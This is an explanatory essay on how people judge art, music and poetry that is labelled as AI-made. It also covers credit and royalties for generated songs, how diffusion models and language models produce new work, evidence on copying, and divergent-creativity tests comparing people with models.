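In a label experiment, researchers give everyone the same work but tell some people that a person made it and others that AI did. Since the work is identical, a reliable difference in ratings must come from the label. In a guessing study, researchers say nothing about the maker and ask people how much they like a work and who they think made it. This is closer to how people come across music and pictures online, but it shows only that the two answers are correlated. Listeners may like a song less because they suspect AI made it, or they may suspect AI made it because they dislike it.

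Experiments that label works as made by a person or by AI measure the human premium, the higher rating people give a work when they believe a person made it. The premium could arise because the AI label lowers ratings or because the human label raises them. Horton and colleagues (2023) found that comparison with AI art can improve people's opinion of human art.

### Labels on music, pictures and stories

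The best-known experiments on AI labels in music are in *AI composer bias* (2023), by the psychologist Daniel Shank and colleagues. People had composed all the music, so every AI label was false. The label made no difference to how much listeners liked electronic music, but it made them like classical excerpts less. Shank and colleagues suggest that electronic music already sounds like AI, so the label has little effect. This is plausible, but He and Sun point out in *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (2026) that nobody has measured it directly.

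He and Sun reviewed 18 listener studies with conflicting results. In one, 120 people liked piano performances less when they believed an AI was playing, although the audio was identical. In another, 64 people heard AI-made pop songs with randomly assigned labels. Listeners did not generally penalize songs labeled as AI-made, and they reported more positive emotion when hearing them. A sample of 64 could easily miss a small penalty, though probably not a large one.

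Wu and Holmes (2026), in *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, asked whether listeners imagined a story while the music played. They used four pieces by composers including Beethoven and Ravel, and four that the program AIVA had modelled on them. Each of 300 people heard all eight pieces, half labelled as human and half as AI. They imagined a story for 57% of the pieces labelled human and 50% of those labelled AI. Whether a person had really composed the piece made no reliable difference.

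The size of the premium for pictures depends on the question asked. In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023) showed 149 people 30 AI-made paintings, each labelled at random as human or AI work. The table gives the premium in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary.

| Question about the painting | Human premium |
|---|---|
| How much do you like it? | 0.17 |
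| How beautiful is it? | 0.22 |
| How profound or meaningful is it? | 0.47 |
| How much money would it be worth? | 0.61 |

The label only slightly changed how much people liked a painting, but it had a much larger effect on how much meaning and worth they saw in it. De Rooij's *Bias against artificial intelligence in visual art*, which pools many such experiments, found the same pattern, with small effects on perception and emotion and a moderate effect on meaning. According to PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, the analysis combined 191 results from experiments published between 2017 and 2024. The results varied so much that de Rooij doubts the bias is a permanent feature of how people see art.

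In *Defending humankind*, Kobe Millet and colleagues found one source of the variation. Across four experiments with 1,708 people, participants judged the same artwork less creative and felt less awe when they thought AI had made it. In the third experiment, the whole difference in awe came from people who believed strongly that only humans can be creative, according to PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable*. So a low rating for creativity may just reflect the rater's theory of creativity. Someone who accepts the intentional agency condition has to mark down a picture labelled as AI-made, so the low mark is no evidence for the condition.

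The largest set of experiments is on writing. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports sixteen experiments with about 27,000 people, run between March 2023 and June 2024. Disclosing AI use lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing*. The researchers tried changing the stories' point of view, describing the AI in human terms and presenting the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably reduced the penalty. The penalty also appeared when the stories were prize-winning work by people.

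The 6.2% penalty in Raj and colleagues' study would be less than half a point even for a poem with the top rating of seven. The penalty in Porter and Machery's experiment was about 0.8 points, but their human label also named a famous poet, while Raj and colleagues usually credited the human version to an unnamed participant in an earlier study. The poet's fame probably explains some of the larger penalty.

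### Enjoying a song and endorsing it

People may forget their objections to AI work unusually quickly when it is music. Andrew Edelblum, who teaches marketing at the University of Dayton, and Joshua Poe, then an undergraduate there, found that 88% of consumers said they preferred human-made music. That preference disappeared within 60 seconds of listening, and people rated an AI-made song as highly as the same song with a human label. But even those who enjoyed it were 15% to 25% less willing to endorse it, according to the University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music — until they press play* (2026). Poe thinks people like AI music but "just don't want to be seen liking it".

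Embarrassment can't be the whole explanation. The abstract of *Liking Without Endorsing* lists relistening among the things people were less willing to do, and anyone can relisten alone with headphones. Some listeners may want to support musicians, or feel that a song they enjoyed is not worth getting attached to.

The same experiments gave a different result for writing, where the penalty remained after people had read the text. Edelblum and Poe think this is because music works more directly on the emotions, while readers have to think about what a text means. Their explanation fits Bellaiche's table, where the label had the most effect on the questions that required the most thought.

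Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026) found a similar split in *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI*. Listeners rated AI-made pop and dance songs above human ones, but telling them a song was AI-made reduced how much they would pay for it and how much they wanted to hear it again. The effect came mainly from pop listeners. In an earlier experiment with only electronic dance music, disclosure did not lower ratings, much as Shank and colleagues had found.

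Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025), in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, told one group of listeners that the music was by AI, told another that it came from film soundtracks, and asked a third to guess its source. Among the 178 participants, general attitude to AI best predicted how much a person liked the music. The researchers measured this attitude after the listening session, so the music may have influenced it.

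### Favourites that people take for human

The largest study of people's guesses about the maker uses the responses to Scott Alexander's test of 50 pictures. Chen and colleagues analysed the 9,152 people who named a favourite and had also judged whether a person made it. Of these people, 76.6% thought their favourite was human-made, while other respondents thought so of the same pictures 54.6% of the time.

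That comparison could mislead, because some people call most pictures human and some pictures look human to nearly everyone. Chen and colleagues therefore gave each person and each picture a separate baseline. After this correction, people were still 22.1 percentage points more likely to say a human had made a picture if they had named it as their favourite. For example, if the baselines gave a person a 50% chance of calling a picture human, that chance would rise to about 72% if the picture were their favourite.

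The link was positive for all 50 pictures. It was almost the same for AI-made favourites (21.8 points) as for human-made ones (22.4), and it was no weaker among people who had never seen any of the pictures before. So the link cannot come only from people recognising famous paintings they love.

Alexander had also asked people for their opinion of AI art, on a scale from 1 (most negative) to 5 (most positive).

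| Opinion of AI art | Chose an AI-made favourite | Thought that AI-made favourite was human | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 80% | 37% |
| 2 | 53% | 78% | 41% |
| 3 | 55% | 69% | 38% |
| 4 | 60% | 64% | 39% |
| 5 | 60% | 56% | 34% |

In every group, including the strongest opponents of AI art, more than a third of people did both. These opponents were the most accurate group on the test overall, at 63.9%, but they recognised an AI-made favourite as AI only 20% of the time. One reason is that they tended to choose AI pictures that looked human-made to everybody. They were also about 9 points more likely than the keenest supporters to mistake the same AI-made favourite for human work.

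Chen and colleagues found a similar link in Porter and Machery's data on poems. There, 230 readers who had no information about the authors rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. Each extra point for quality on the seven-point scale raised the chance that they guessed "human" by 11.5 percentage points. This misled readers, because they generally preferred the AI poems.

Chen and colleagues consider four explanations for the link, and more than one may be true:

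- Belief may change enjoyment, so that people like a picture more because they think a person made it. The link was strongest among opponents of AI art (24.8 points against 16.6 among its keenest supporters), as this explanation predicts. The poems agree too. Readers rated poems they believed to be human 0.89 points higher than those they believed to be AI, which is close to the 0.81 points that labels produced.
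- Enjoyment may change belief. People who are moved by a picture may infer that there must be a human mind behind it, which Chen and colleagues call the "beauty-is-human" inference. This would explain why the link is still substantial among people who think highly of AI art. Some respondents also gave reasons of this kind, such as that a picture "seems to have artistic vision", though only 1.7% of the written explanations mentioned merit at all.
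- Something in the viewer's response to a picture may cause both judgments. A viewer who senses a purpose in the arrangement of a scene may like it for that and think it human for the same reason.
- People may want their answers to be consistent, and so avoid naming as their favourite a picture they have just called AI.

The data can't separate these explanations because nobody changed what people enjoyed or believed while keeping everything else the same. In the picture test, people named their favourite last, so they could have chosen among pictures they had already judged to be human. The poetry readers gave their ratings first, but they may have formed a suspicion while reading. The link was stronger among opponents, but that could be because they value human authorship more or because they are more convinced that only people can make beautiful things. The second would favour the beauty-is-human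 inference.

Chen and colleagues suggest an experiment based on older research, which found that people in a good mood report more satisfaction with their lives, but that the effect is much weaker when someone points out an incidental cause of the mood. Researchers could play pleasant background music to improve viewers' mood and remind only some of them that it was playing. If viewers treat their pleasure as evidence of a human maker, the reminder should weaken the link between enjoying a work and believing a human made it. If the belief causes the enjoyment, the reminder should make little difference.

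### Whether the premium is a bias or a reason

People like a wine more when they are falsely told it is expensive. That is a bias, because the price is not part of the taste. Rating a work higher because they believe a human made it may be a similar mistake, depending on whether the maker is part of what they are judging.

Philosophers debated the same question about forgeries long before AI. The philosopher Denis Dutton held that every artwork is the end product of a performance, and that judging it partly means judging what somebody achieved. His 1979 essay "Artistic Crimes" describes a listener dazzled by the speed of a recording of Liszt's *Transcendental Études*. A friend then says that the pianist played at practice tempo and the engineers sped up the tape. The recording sounds the same, but the pianist did not achieve the speed the listener admired.

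In 2007, critics learned that many of the acclaimed late recordings of the British pianist Joyce Hatto were other pianists' performances, some of them slightly altered in speed. Some critics had praised her as a neglected genius. They were wrong about her, but their judgment of the playing may still have been right. Similarly, a listener who learns that the AI music generator Suno generated a difficult vocal phrase has reason to stop admiring the singer's breath control, but no reason to think the phrase sounds worse.

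In 2012 the psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom tested whether ordinary people think about art as Dutton did. They described objects that somebody had duplicated exactly, and people valued original artworks more than the duplicates. Newman and Bloom traced the preference partly to the idea of art as a unique creative performance, and partly to the artist's physical contact with the object. The second reason is harder to defend, and it hardly applies to recorded music because the singer never touched the listener's copy.

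In *The Transfiguration of the Commonplace* (1981), the American philosopher Arthur Danto argued that what makes something an artwork, and what it is about, depend on history and interpretation that the eye cannot see. He imagined a row of identical red canvases. One shows the Red Sea after the Israelites have crossed it and the Egyptians have drowned. Another is a clever Moscow landscape called *Red Square*, a third is a minimalist painting with the same title, and a fourth is only a surface covered with red paint and is not an artwork.

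If Danto is right, two ballads that people can't tell apart may still be unequal as works, because the maker can matter. But his argument doesn't show that the human ballad is better, or that a human maker always adds value. A prompter who uses a generated picture to make a point could be in the same position as the minimalist painter, and a person who paints a wall red has made no art.

### Why originality cannot be heard

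The case for taking a work's history into account is strongest for originality. The philosopher Jerrold Levinson gave the example of Mendelssohn's overture to *A Midsummer Night's Dream* in his 1980 paper "What a Musical Work Is". The overture, written in 1826, was strikingly original because nobody had written music of such delicate colour before. If a composer had written the same notes in 1900, the piece would have sounded the same but been unoriginal.

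A work is original in relation to the works that came before it, and a recording does not contain that information. Knowing the date of composition as well is still not enough to judge the composer's creativity. If the composer of 1900 had never heard any Mendelssohn, writing the overture would have been a marvellous act of personal creativity in Boden's sense, but not of historical creativity, because it came 74 years late. Copying the overture would not have been creative in either sense.

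Most of Porter and Machery's readers seldom read poetry, so they had little to compare the poems with when they rated originality. This weakens their blind ratings as evidence about originality. Someone who had never read Chaucer could honestly find the lines that ChatGPT copied from *The Canterbury Tales* original, even though they are more than six hundred years old.

The history relevant to judging an AI-generated song includes the model's training data. In a 2024 court filing, Suno said it had trained its model on essentially all music of reasonable quality on the open internet. Nobody can compare a new chorus with all of that by ear. A listener who learns that Suno made a song therefore has some reason to suspect that its best phrase closely resembles one in an existing recording. The suspicion could be wrong, and human songwriters also borrow, sometimes without realising it.

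A natural reply is that people can enjoy a song without knowing anything about its maker. The English critic Clive Bell wrote in 1914 that to appreciate art "we need bring with us nothing from life". In 1965 the philosopher Alfred Lessing applied a similar idea to forgery, using *The Supper at Emmaus* as his main case. The Dutch forger Han van Meegeren painted it in the 1930s, and a leading expert hailed it as a masterpiece by Vermeer. Van Meegeren's confession in 1945 did not change the canvas. Lessing thought the painting was as beautiful as before but lacked originality, which is a fact about the history of art.

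Lessing's reply is convincing about beauty but does not challenge the argument about originality. It also fits the Dayton result, in which people who pressed play enjoyed the song whatever the label. But enjoyment and knowledge may be less separate than Bell believed. Listeners in Wu and Holmes's experiment imagined fewer stories when they believed that nobody had composed the music, so the label reduced what they got from it. Bell could answer that they should have ignored the label, but many people listen to songs partly for a sense of company, and it is reasonable for them to care whether a person made the music.

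Preferring work because it is labelled as human-made is a bias in some judgments but reasonable in others. A label cannot change a picture's brightness, so people who see the colours differently after reading it are making a mistake. Rating the same prose as worse written because of its label is also hard to justify. But a person who ignored the maker when judging originality or achievement would leave out most of the evidence. In Bellaiche's experiment, the preference is largest for meaning and monetary value, where the maker is most relevant, and much smaller for liking and beauty. It therefore looks less like simple prejudice than its critics suggest, although part of it is prejudice.

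### Who gets the credit

If people value a song partly as an achievement, they need to know whose achievement it is. A generated song could be credited to the model, the person who wrote the prompt, the company that built the model, or the musicians whose recordings the model learned from.

Suno's model contributes most of the notes, but people also use credit to decide whom to thank and pay, and whom to blame if the tune turns out to be stolen. The model can't spend money or answer for a theft, so naming it as the composer would let listeners know how the song was made, but not whom to thank, pay or blame.

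The prompter's share of the credit depends on how much they did. Glorywave wrote the lyrics of the MEOMURU ballad and reworked its tune, so they have a good claim to much of it, while someone who typed "sad rock ballad" has a claim to little more than the idea. The law already makes a similar, rough distinction. The Velvet Sundown, a band whose songs and publicity photographs came from AI, had more than a million monthly listeners on Spotify in 2025. Sag, in *Competition from AI music, Country Girls Make Do*, notes that the US Copyright Office would not regard its songs as copyrightable, although Spotify seems willing to pay royalties on such music.

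The company's claim to credit resembles an instrument maker's but is stronger. Antonio Stradivari gets credit for his violins, not for the sonatas people play on them. Unlike a violin, the company's product supplies a melody, an arrangement and a singer on request. But the company's engineers didn't choose any particular melody, and most of what makes the result sound like a good ballad came from the recordings.

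The musicians' claim is clearest when a generator imitates one of them. The Chilean producer Mauricio Bustos, who works as FlowGPT, used AI to make a song in the style of the Puerto Rican star Bad Bunny. The University of Cape Town's *Generative AI, Authorship, and the Dialectics of Imitation* (2026) reports his defence that such tools let people make music without a record label, expensive equipment or a good singing voice. That is a real benefit, but much of the song's appeal came from a voice and style that Bad Bunny had made famous and had not agreed to let Bustos use.

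If engineers removed any one songwriter from the training data, an ordinary generated ballad would probably sound much the same, but if they removed every songwriter, there would be no ballad. Each musician therefore has only a tiny claim to the ballad, though together they have a very large one. Anderton's *And So the Backlash Begins* quotes a survey for Deezer in which 73% of people thought it unethical to make new AI music from copyrighted material without the original artist's approval.

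The musicians also lose money when nobody credits them. Streaming services generally divide a pool of royalties according to each track's share of streams, as Friedrichsen and colleagues explain, so an AI track's earnings reduce what other musicians receive. Wu and Holmes add that passing off AI music as human may make it more meaningful to listeners, but deprives the musicians behind the training data of credit and payment.

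Songwriters have dealt with a similar problem before. Bar owners couldn't trace and pay every composer whose songs came over the radio, so collecting societies sell a single licence and share out the fees. In 2025 the Swedish society STIM began offering a similar licence to AI companies. The fees can pay songwriters for their joint contribution, but a listener who loves a generated chorus still can't find out which songwriters contributed to it.

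## How generative models produce something new

Whether a generated chorus came from somebody's record is a question about how the program made it, and the recombination view depends on the answer too. Researchers have made the most progress in explaining how programs do this with small picture generators, some with rhyming verse, and the least with songs.

### Why a perfect diffusion model would only copy

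A diffusion model learns to estimate the noise added to a training picture. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) starts from other researchers' finding that a model that did this perfectly would never produce a new picture.

Suppose the training set holds only two pictures, a lighthouse and a cow. Given a noisy picture, the best a program can do is work out how probable it is that the picture started as the lighthouse and how probable that it started as the cow. It then moves the noisy picture towards both, in proportion to those probabilities. They depend on how close the noisy picture is to each original:

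probability of a training picture = e^(−d²/2v) ÷ (sum of e^(−d²/2v) over all the training pictures)

Here d² is the sum of the squared differences between the pixels of the two pictures, and v is the amount of noise at that step. The full calculation also dims the training pictures to match the noisy one. Say v is 1, and d² is 100 for the lighthouse and 102 for the cow. The probabilities are then 73% and 27%, so the next step moves the picture mostly towards the lighthouse. If that step changes the distances to 90 and 100, the probability of the lighthouse rises to more than 99%. Each step makes the probabilities more unequal, and the process ends with an exact copy of the lighthouse.

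The same thing happens with a million training pictures. Kamb and Ganguli conclude that diffusion models can be original only by failing at the task their engineers set. Real models do produce new pictures, so the question is why their failures look like sensible pictures rather than a mess.

### Mosaics of training pictures

Kamb and Ganguli studied diffusion models that use only convolutional networks, an older design for processing images. These networks have two built-in limits. The first, locality, is that the network decides how to change each pixel using only a small window of pixels around it. The second, equivariance, is that it applies the same calculation at every position, so shifting the input to the left also shifts the output to the left.

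They then worked out the best estimate a program could make under these limits. With equivariance alone, the program can only reproduce whole training pictures shifted to a new position. With locality alone, each window moves towards whichever training picture has the most similar window in that place, so the top left corner can become part of the lighthouse while the bottom right becomes part of the cow. With both limits, a window can also move towards a patch from anywhere in any training picture, so a piece of sky from a top corner can end up in the middle.

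At the end, every pixel has the colour of the central pixel in the training patch that its surroundings most resemble. Kamb and Ganguli call the result a patch mosaic. Their simplest example uses two training pictures, one all black and one all white, and windows of three by three pixels. A perfect program could produce only those two pictures, but the limited one can produce any black and white pattern in which each pixel has the same colour as most of the pixels in its window. That includes stripes two pixels wide, but not a single black dot on white.

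The number of possible mosaics grows very quickly. Ten training pictures, each cut into nine squares, give a sense of the scale, though this is a simplification because real windows overlap.

| Rule for filling the nine squares | Possible pictures |
|---|---|
| Copy a whole training picture | 10 |
| Fill each square from the same place in any picture | 10⁹, or a billion |
| Fill each square from any place in any picture | 90⁹, or about 4 × 10¹⁷ |
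| Fill from the same place, but after the first square only two of the ten candidates fit their neighbours | 10 × 2⁸, or 2,560 |

Most of the billion pictures would be nonsense, such as a cow's leg joined to a lamp. Requiring neighbouring patches to agree removes most of them, but the last row still has 256 times as many pictures as the training set.

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the finished pictures. They used four collections of small images: handwritten digits, clothes, animals and vehicles, and celebrities' faces. For the best-predicted type of network in each collection, the median r² was about 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. The formula used only one thing from the trained networks, the size of the window at each step, which starts large and shrinks. So for these models the theory predicts,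 without any training of its own, which new picture will come from a given sample of noise.

It also explains a familiar defect. The networks trained on clothes sometimes produced trousers with three legs or tops with three arms, and the formula produced the same errors. In the late steps the windows are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture turns into a sleeve with no information about how many sleeves the picture already has.

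However, the theory covers only simple models. Most image generators that people use also have attention, a mechanism that lets every part of a picture affect every other part. When Kamb and Ganguli applied their formula to a model with attention, the median r² fell to 0.77, which is well above the 0.48 for a theory of pure copying but leaves a good deal unexplained. Where the formula predicted a rough mosaic, the model often produced a recognisable object against a smoother background. The theory does not yet explain how.

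Bechara, Neogi and colleagues (2026), in *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion*, extend the idea to models in which each pixel takes one of a few fixed values, much as a word comes from a fixed vocabulary. They first ran the perfect program for this case and found that in every run more than 98.8% of the result matched the nearest training picture. They then trained networks with limited windows, using eight possible values per pixel. The network's preferred value for a pixel agreed with the formula's 92% of the time with three-by-three windows and 82% of the time with seven-by-seven windows. A larger window can hold far more patterns, so the training pictures contain few close matches for it and the network has to do something other than look them up. Bechara and colleagues leave models with attention to future work.

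The other paper, *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory* (Neogi and Iqbal, 2026), examines how a model that works on small windows of a picture can produce large shapes. It treats the picture as a physical system in which each point directly affects only its neighbours. Over many steps those effects spread, so distant pixels come to depend on each other. In a toy example and in images of handwritten digits, this dependence grew as a simple equation for random motion predicts.

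### Does a language model plan its rhymes?

Although a language model strings a poem together one token at a time, it doesn't necessarily wait until the last word of a line to find a rhyme. In March 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku often identified possible rhyming words before it began writing a line.

The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To find out when the model chose "rabbit", they trained a second program to break its internal activity into features, patterns that become active in response to something recognisable, such as a particular word or a rhyming sound. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line.

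That alone would not show that the features affected the line, so the researchers altered them. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" from another poem, the model became likely to end with "green", although it doesn't rhyme. The change worked only when made at the line break. The researchers also added chosen words in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. It usually rewrote the whole line to fit the word. Given a first line about moonlight, for example, it moved the scene to a meadow to end on "green".

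This is good evidence of planning, because when the researchers changed the plan, the line changed too. But they found such features in only about half the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed them in the rest, or the model may not always plan. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the test on Claude, so other researchers turned to open models, whose parameters anyone can download.

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's internal activity over many first lines that ended in one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added the difference between the two averages while the model read a new first line. The second line then usually ended in the new rhyme, and the words before the rhyme changed too. After a line ending in "wing", one model continued "Soaring above where true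 joy will sing", but when the researchers steered it towards "light" it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Maar and colleagues also removed the first line and the last word of the second, and asked each model to fill in the missing word. Every model chose the original rhyming word more often than chance would predict, so the rest of the line must have pointed towards it. They concluded that all these models plan, even the smallest.

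However, the change worked reliably only at the last word of the first line. At the line break, where Claude's plan had appeared, it had a strong effect in just two sizes of Google's Gemma models, with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters. Altering the activity at the word "wing" is a lot like replacing the word, so a model that planned nothing and returned to the first line only when it needed a rhyme would also change its ending.

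Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard for planning: an internal signal must both cause the later word and shape the words leading up to it. They began with a task easier than verse, completing the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which calls for "an" only because "accountant" comes next. They tested models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Only the largest consistently chose "an", and the two smallest always chose "a". The researchers found features for "accountant" active before the article. Turning them off made "an" less likely, and turning them up made it more likely in models that had got it wrong.

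The same models showed less planning in couplets. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the second line's rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models. But the new lines led up to the new rhyme no better than the original lines did. The models usually wrote most of the second line with little sign of planning. Near the end, features for line endings became active, and the model then retrieved the rhyming sound from the line above.

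This seems to contradict Maar and colleagues, who tested some models from the same family, but the results may be compatible. Hanna and Ameisen sometimes found a feature for a word such as "night" that became active just in time for the model to write "in the night". Preparing a three-word phrase like this would be enough to make a missing last word easier to guess, but it is far less than planning a whole line.

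A third study, *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026), separated the information a model contains from the information it uses. Ma and Rui trained simple programs to predict the coming rhyme from a model's activity at the line break. The predictions improved with model size in all three families, Qwen, Gemma and Meta's Llama. They then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a poem that had a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B, where it worked 63% of the time at the best point, a rough estimate based on five pairs of prompts. In the others, including a Llama with 70 billion parameters, the rhyme still depended on the last word of the first line. So size alone doesn't produce a plan at the line break, and finding a rhyme in a model's activity doesn't prove that the model uses it there.

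The most sceptical result is from *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, September 2026), which repeated the key parts of Anthropic's experiment on four small open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When Jacopin added a word's feature at the line break, one model began the next line with that word in 703 of 720 lines, and the rhyme at the end stayed the same. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", where "Around" is the added word and "out" keeps the poem's own rhyme.

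Because the tool that produced Jacopin's features was imperfect, he also ran a test without it. He took two poems that differed only in the last word of the third line and copied all the model's internal activity at the line break from one to the other. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he copied nothing, a difference that chance could explain. The test was large enough to detect an effect in about one line in seventy.

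Jacopin calls this "a boundary condition rather than a refutation", which is fair because his models are tiny by current standards. He estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is a hundred to a thousand times their size. All these studies fit the view that most open models find a rhyme when they need it and may prepare the last few words, while a few choose an ending before they begin the line. Nobody has published a comparable test of the largest models of 2026. Many of those can also write out a plan in a working text, so whether they plan internally matters less to the finished poem.

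### What researchers have found inside song generators

Song generators have no hand-written rules like Cope's, and researchers have begun to look for what these models learn instead. *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (Singh, Cherep and Maes, 2025) examines MusicGen, an open generator from Meta that predicts music token by token.

Singh and colleagues played MusicGen about 160,000 clips, most of them around ten seconds long, and recorded its internal activity. A second program learned to describe that activity as a short list of features from a very large set, similar to the features that Anthropic's researchers looked for in Claude. Singh and colleagues discarded features that were active in more than a quarter of the clips as too vague, and those active in fewer than 1% as too rare to interpret. This left thousands of features for the larger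 MusicGen model in some settings, but rarely more than a hundred for the smaller one.

To learn what a feature stands for, someone has to listen to the clips that activate it most. Doing this for a single version of the second program could take about 18 hours, so Singh and colleagues had Google's Gemini suggest labels, checked them with other programs, and asked human listeners to judge a selection.

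Many features matched categories that musicians already use, such as genres, instruments and kinds of sound. Others picked out clips that clearly shared something music theory has no standard name for. The researchers also used features to steer the generator. By strengthening one feature while giving the generator the prompt "Simple melody", they could make the result more like the clips that activated that feature.

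The finding counts against the idea that MusicGen stores only scraps of recordings, because a feature for a genre applies to thousands of pieces that share no particular notes. Still, a feature does not explain how MusicGen produces a finished song. The unnamed patterns could be real regularities that theorists have missed or products of the method, and Gemini's labels are not enough to tell which. Strengthening a feature shows that it can affect the music, but not how MusicGen normally uses it.

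In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) studied DiffRhythm, a song generator that uses diffusion. They linked features of its compressed audio code to pitch, loudness and timbre, the quality that distinguishes a flute from a violin. This let them follow how each property emerges as the noise turns into music, but it doesn't explain why the generator arrives at one tune and not another. Kamb and Ganguli predicted new small pictures before the generator made them, and nobody has yet done the same for songs.

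### Copying

A generator that can make new work may also copy its training data. In theory, a diffusion model that did its training task perfectly would only reproduce its training pictures, and a network gets closer to this when it has enough capacity and trains for long enough on few enough pictures. Repetition also makes copying more likely. When a line of verse appears thousands of times in the training text, a language model learns to give each next word in the line a probability close to 100%.

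Rates of copying seem to be low on average. In 2023 a team led by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini picked the 350,000 most duplicated images in the training data of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, and generated 500 pictures from each image's caption. The team found near-copies of about a hundred of the training images, or roughly three in every ten thousand. The same year, Google researchers gave their music generator MusicLM up to ten seconds of a training song and compared its five-second continuation with the original. Fewer than 0.2% of the continuations matched exactly and about 1% approximately.

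These figures come from old models, and each depends on how the researchers defined a copy. A generator that took a famous melody, moved it to another key and gave it to a new singer could pass a test like Google's, even though the result might infringe copyright. When the major record companies sued Suno and its rival Udio in 2024, they included examples that closely resembled well-known songs, among them Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode". The labels had prompted the generators with the songs' lyrics and descriptions of their style. The examples show that the generators could produce close imitations, but not how often they do so for someone who isn't trying to get one.

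Copying is probably most common where users ask for the style of a famous artist, as when ChatGPT reproduced lines by Chaucer and Dickinson. Even if only one in a thousand of the 90,000 AI-made tracks that reach Deezer each day contained a near-copy, that would be 90 a day.

### Recombination of what?

Whether these programs merely recombine existing work depends on the size and kind of the parts. They recombine existing words or notes, as Emily Dickinson did with words in her poems, but mostly not whole passages, because long copies are uncommon.

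The recombination view is almost literally true of small convolutional picture models, which build their pictures from patches of training pictures. The results are even closer to cut and paste than EMI's mazurkas, since EMI at least followed a borrowed plan for the whole piece. This version of the view also has the merit of being testable, because it specifies the parts and predicts the finished picture, so the output of trained networks could have proved it wrong.

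In the carrot and rabbit example, the model combined the sound of "grab it" with the subject of carrots, found a word that suited both, and wrote a sentence that led to it. In Boden's terms this is combining. The model learned the sound, the subject and the grammar from existing texts, so a defender of the recombination view can still say it put learned parts together. But "patches" describes these parts poorly, because they are abstract and the training data need not contain the result or any large piece of it.

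Calling a song "mere" recombination is harder to justify when the parts are abstract patterns, because most of the difficulty lies in finding patterns that fit together. The claim also becomes hard to test, since if any learned pattern can count as a part, however general, no song a machine could produce would count against it. For generators like Suno, recombination of abstract patterns is a reasonable guess, and MusicGen's features give it some support. Explaining a particular chorus this way would require identifying which patterns went into it and why the generator combined them.

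## Whether people and machines create in the same way

Even a complete explanation of how Suno made a particular chorus would not show how people write choruses. If a machine such as EMI, Deep Blue or Suno succeeds without some feature, like feelings, its success shows only that the feature is not necessary for the task. People may still rely on it, just as birds fly by flapping their wings although aeroplanes do not.

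Equally good work is also weak evidence that two makers work alike, because there are many ways to reach a right answer. Shared habits and mistakes are much better evidence. Two pupils who get every sum right may simply both be good at arithmetic, but if both write that seven eights are 54 and misspell "parallel" in the same way, one has probably copied from the other. So when people and machines take the same test, their scores are often the least useful part of the result for judging whether they work alike.

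### Ten words as different as possible

Most of these tests measure divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many varied ideas. In one of the simplest, the Divergent Association Task, test-takers name ten nouns as different from each other as possible. Scoring relies on word vectors, lists of numbers that a program computes from the contexts in which each word appears in a huge amount of web text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors.

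similarity of two words = (v · w) ÷ (length of v × length of w)

score = 100 × (1 − average similarity of all the pairs)

Here v and w are the vectors of the two words, and v · w is what you get by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and close to 0 for words that are barely related.

In a list of three words, "guitar", "violin" and "gravel", the similarity might be 0.6 for guitar and violin, 0.1 for guitar and gravel, and 0.2 for violin and gravel. The average would be 0.3, so the score would be 70. If replacing "violin" with "mercy" brought all three similarities to 0.1, the score would rise to 90. In practice, researchers usually score the first seven valid words, which form 21 pairs, and scores typically fall between 50 and 100.

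*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared 100,000 English-speaking people with language models released between January 2023 and June 2025. Several models beat the average person, but none reached the average of the top half of people. At a high temperature setting, GPT-4 averaged 85.6, which was better than 72% of the human scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the average of the top half is higher than about 79% of all scores, so GPT-4 could beat 72% of people and still fall short of it.

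Larger models do better, but the gains shrink as the models grow. Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, gave the task 700 times to each of 35 models, which had between 14 million and 2.4 trillion parameters. Within a family of models, ten times as many parameters was associated with a gain of about 1.5 points, which is small beside the standard deviation of 6.6 in people's scores. The fitted curve peaks at roughly 100 billion parameters and then falls, but the fall may not be real, because the type of curve Zhuo and colleagues chose has to turn down somewhere. The sizes of the OpenAI and Anthropic models are outside estimates.

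Whether the average model outscores the average person depends on which people researchers test. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) reports averages of 81.1 for models and 78.4 for people. The 26,585 people in Zhuo and colleagues' comparison averaged 80.9, which would nearly eliminate the models' lead.

### The same words again and again

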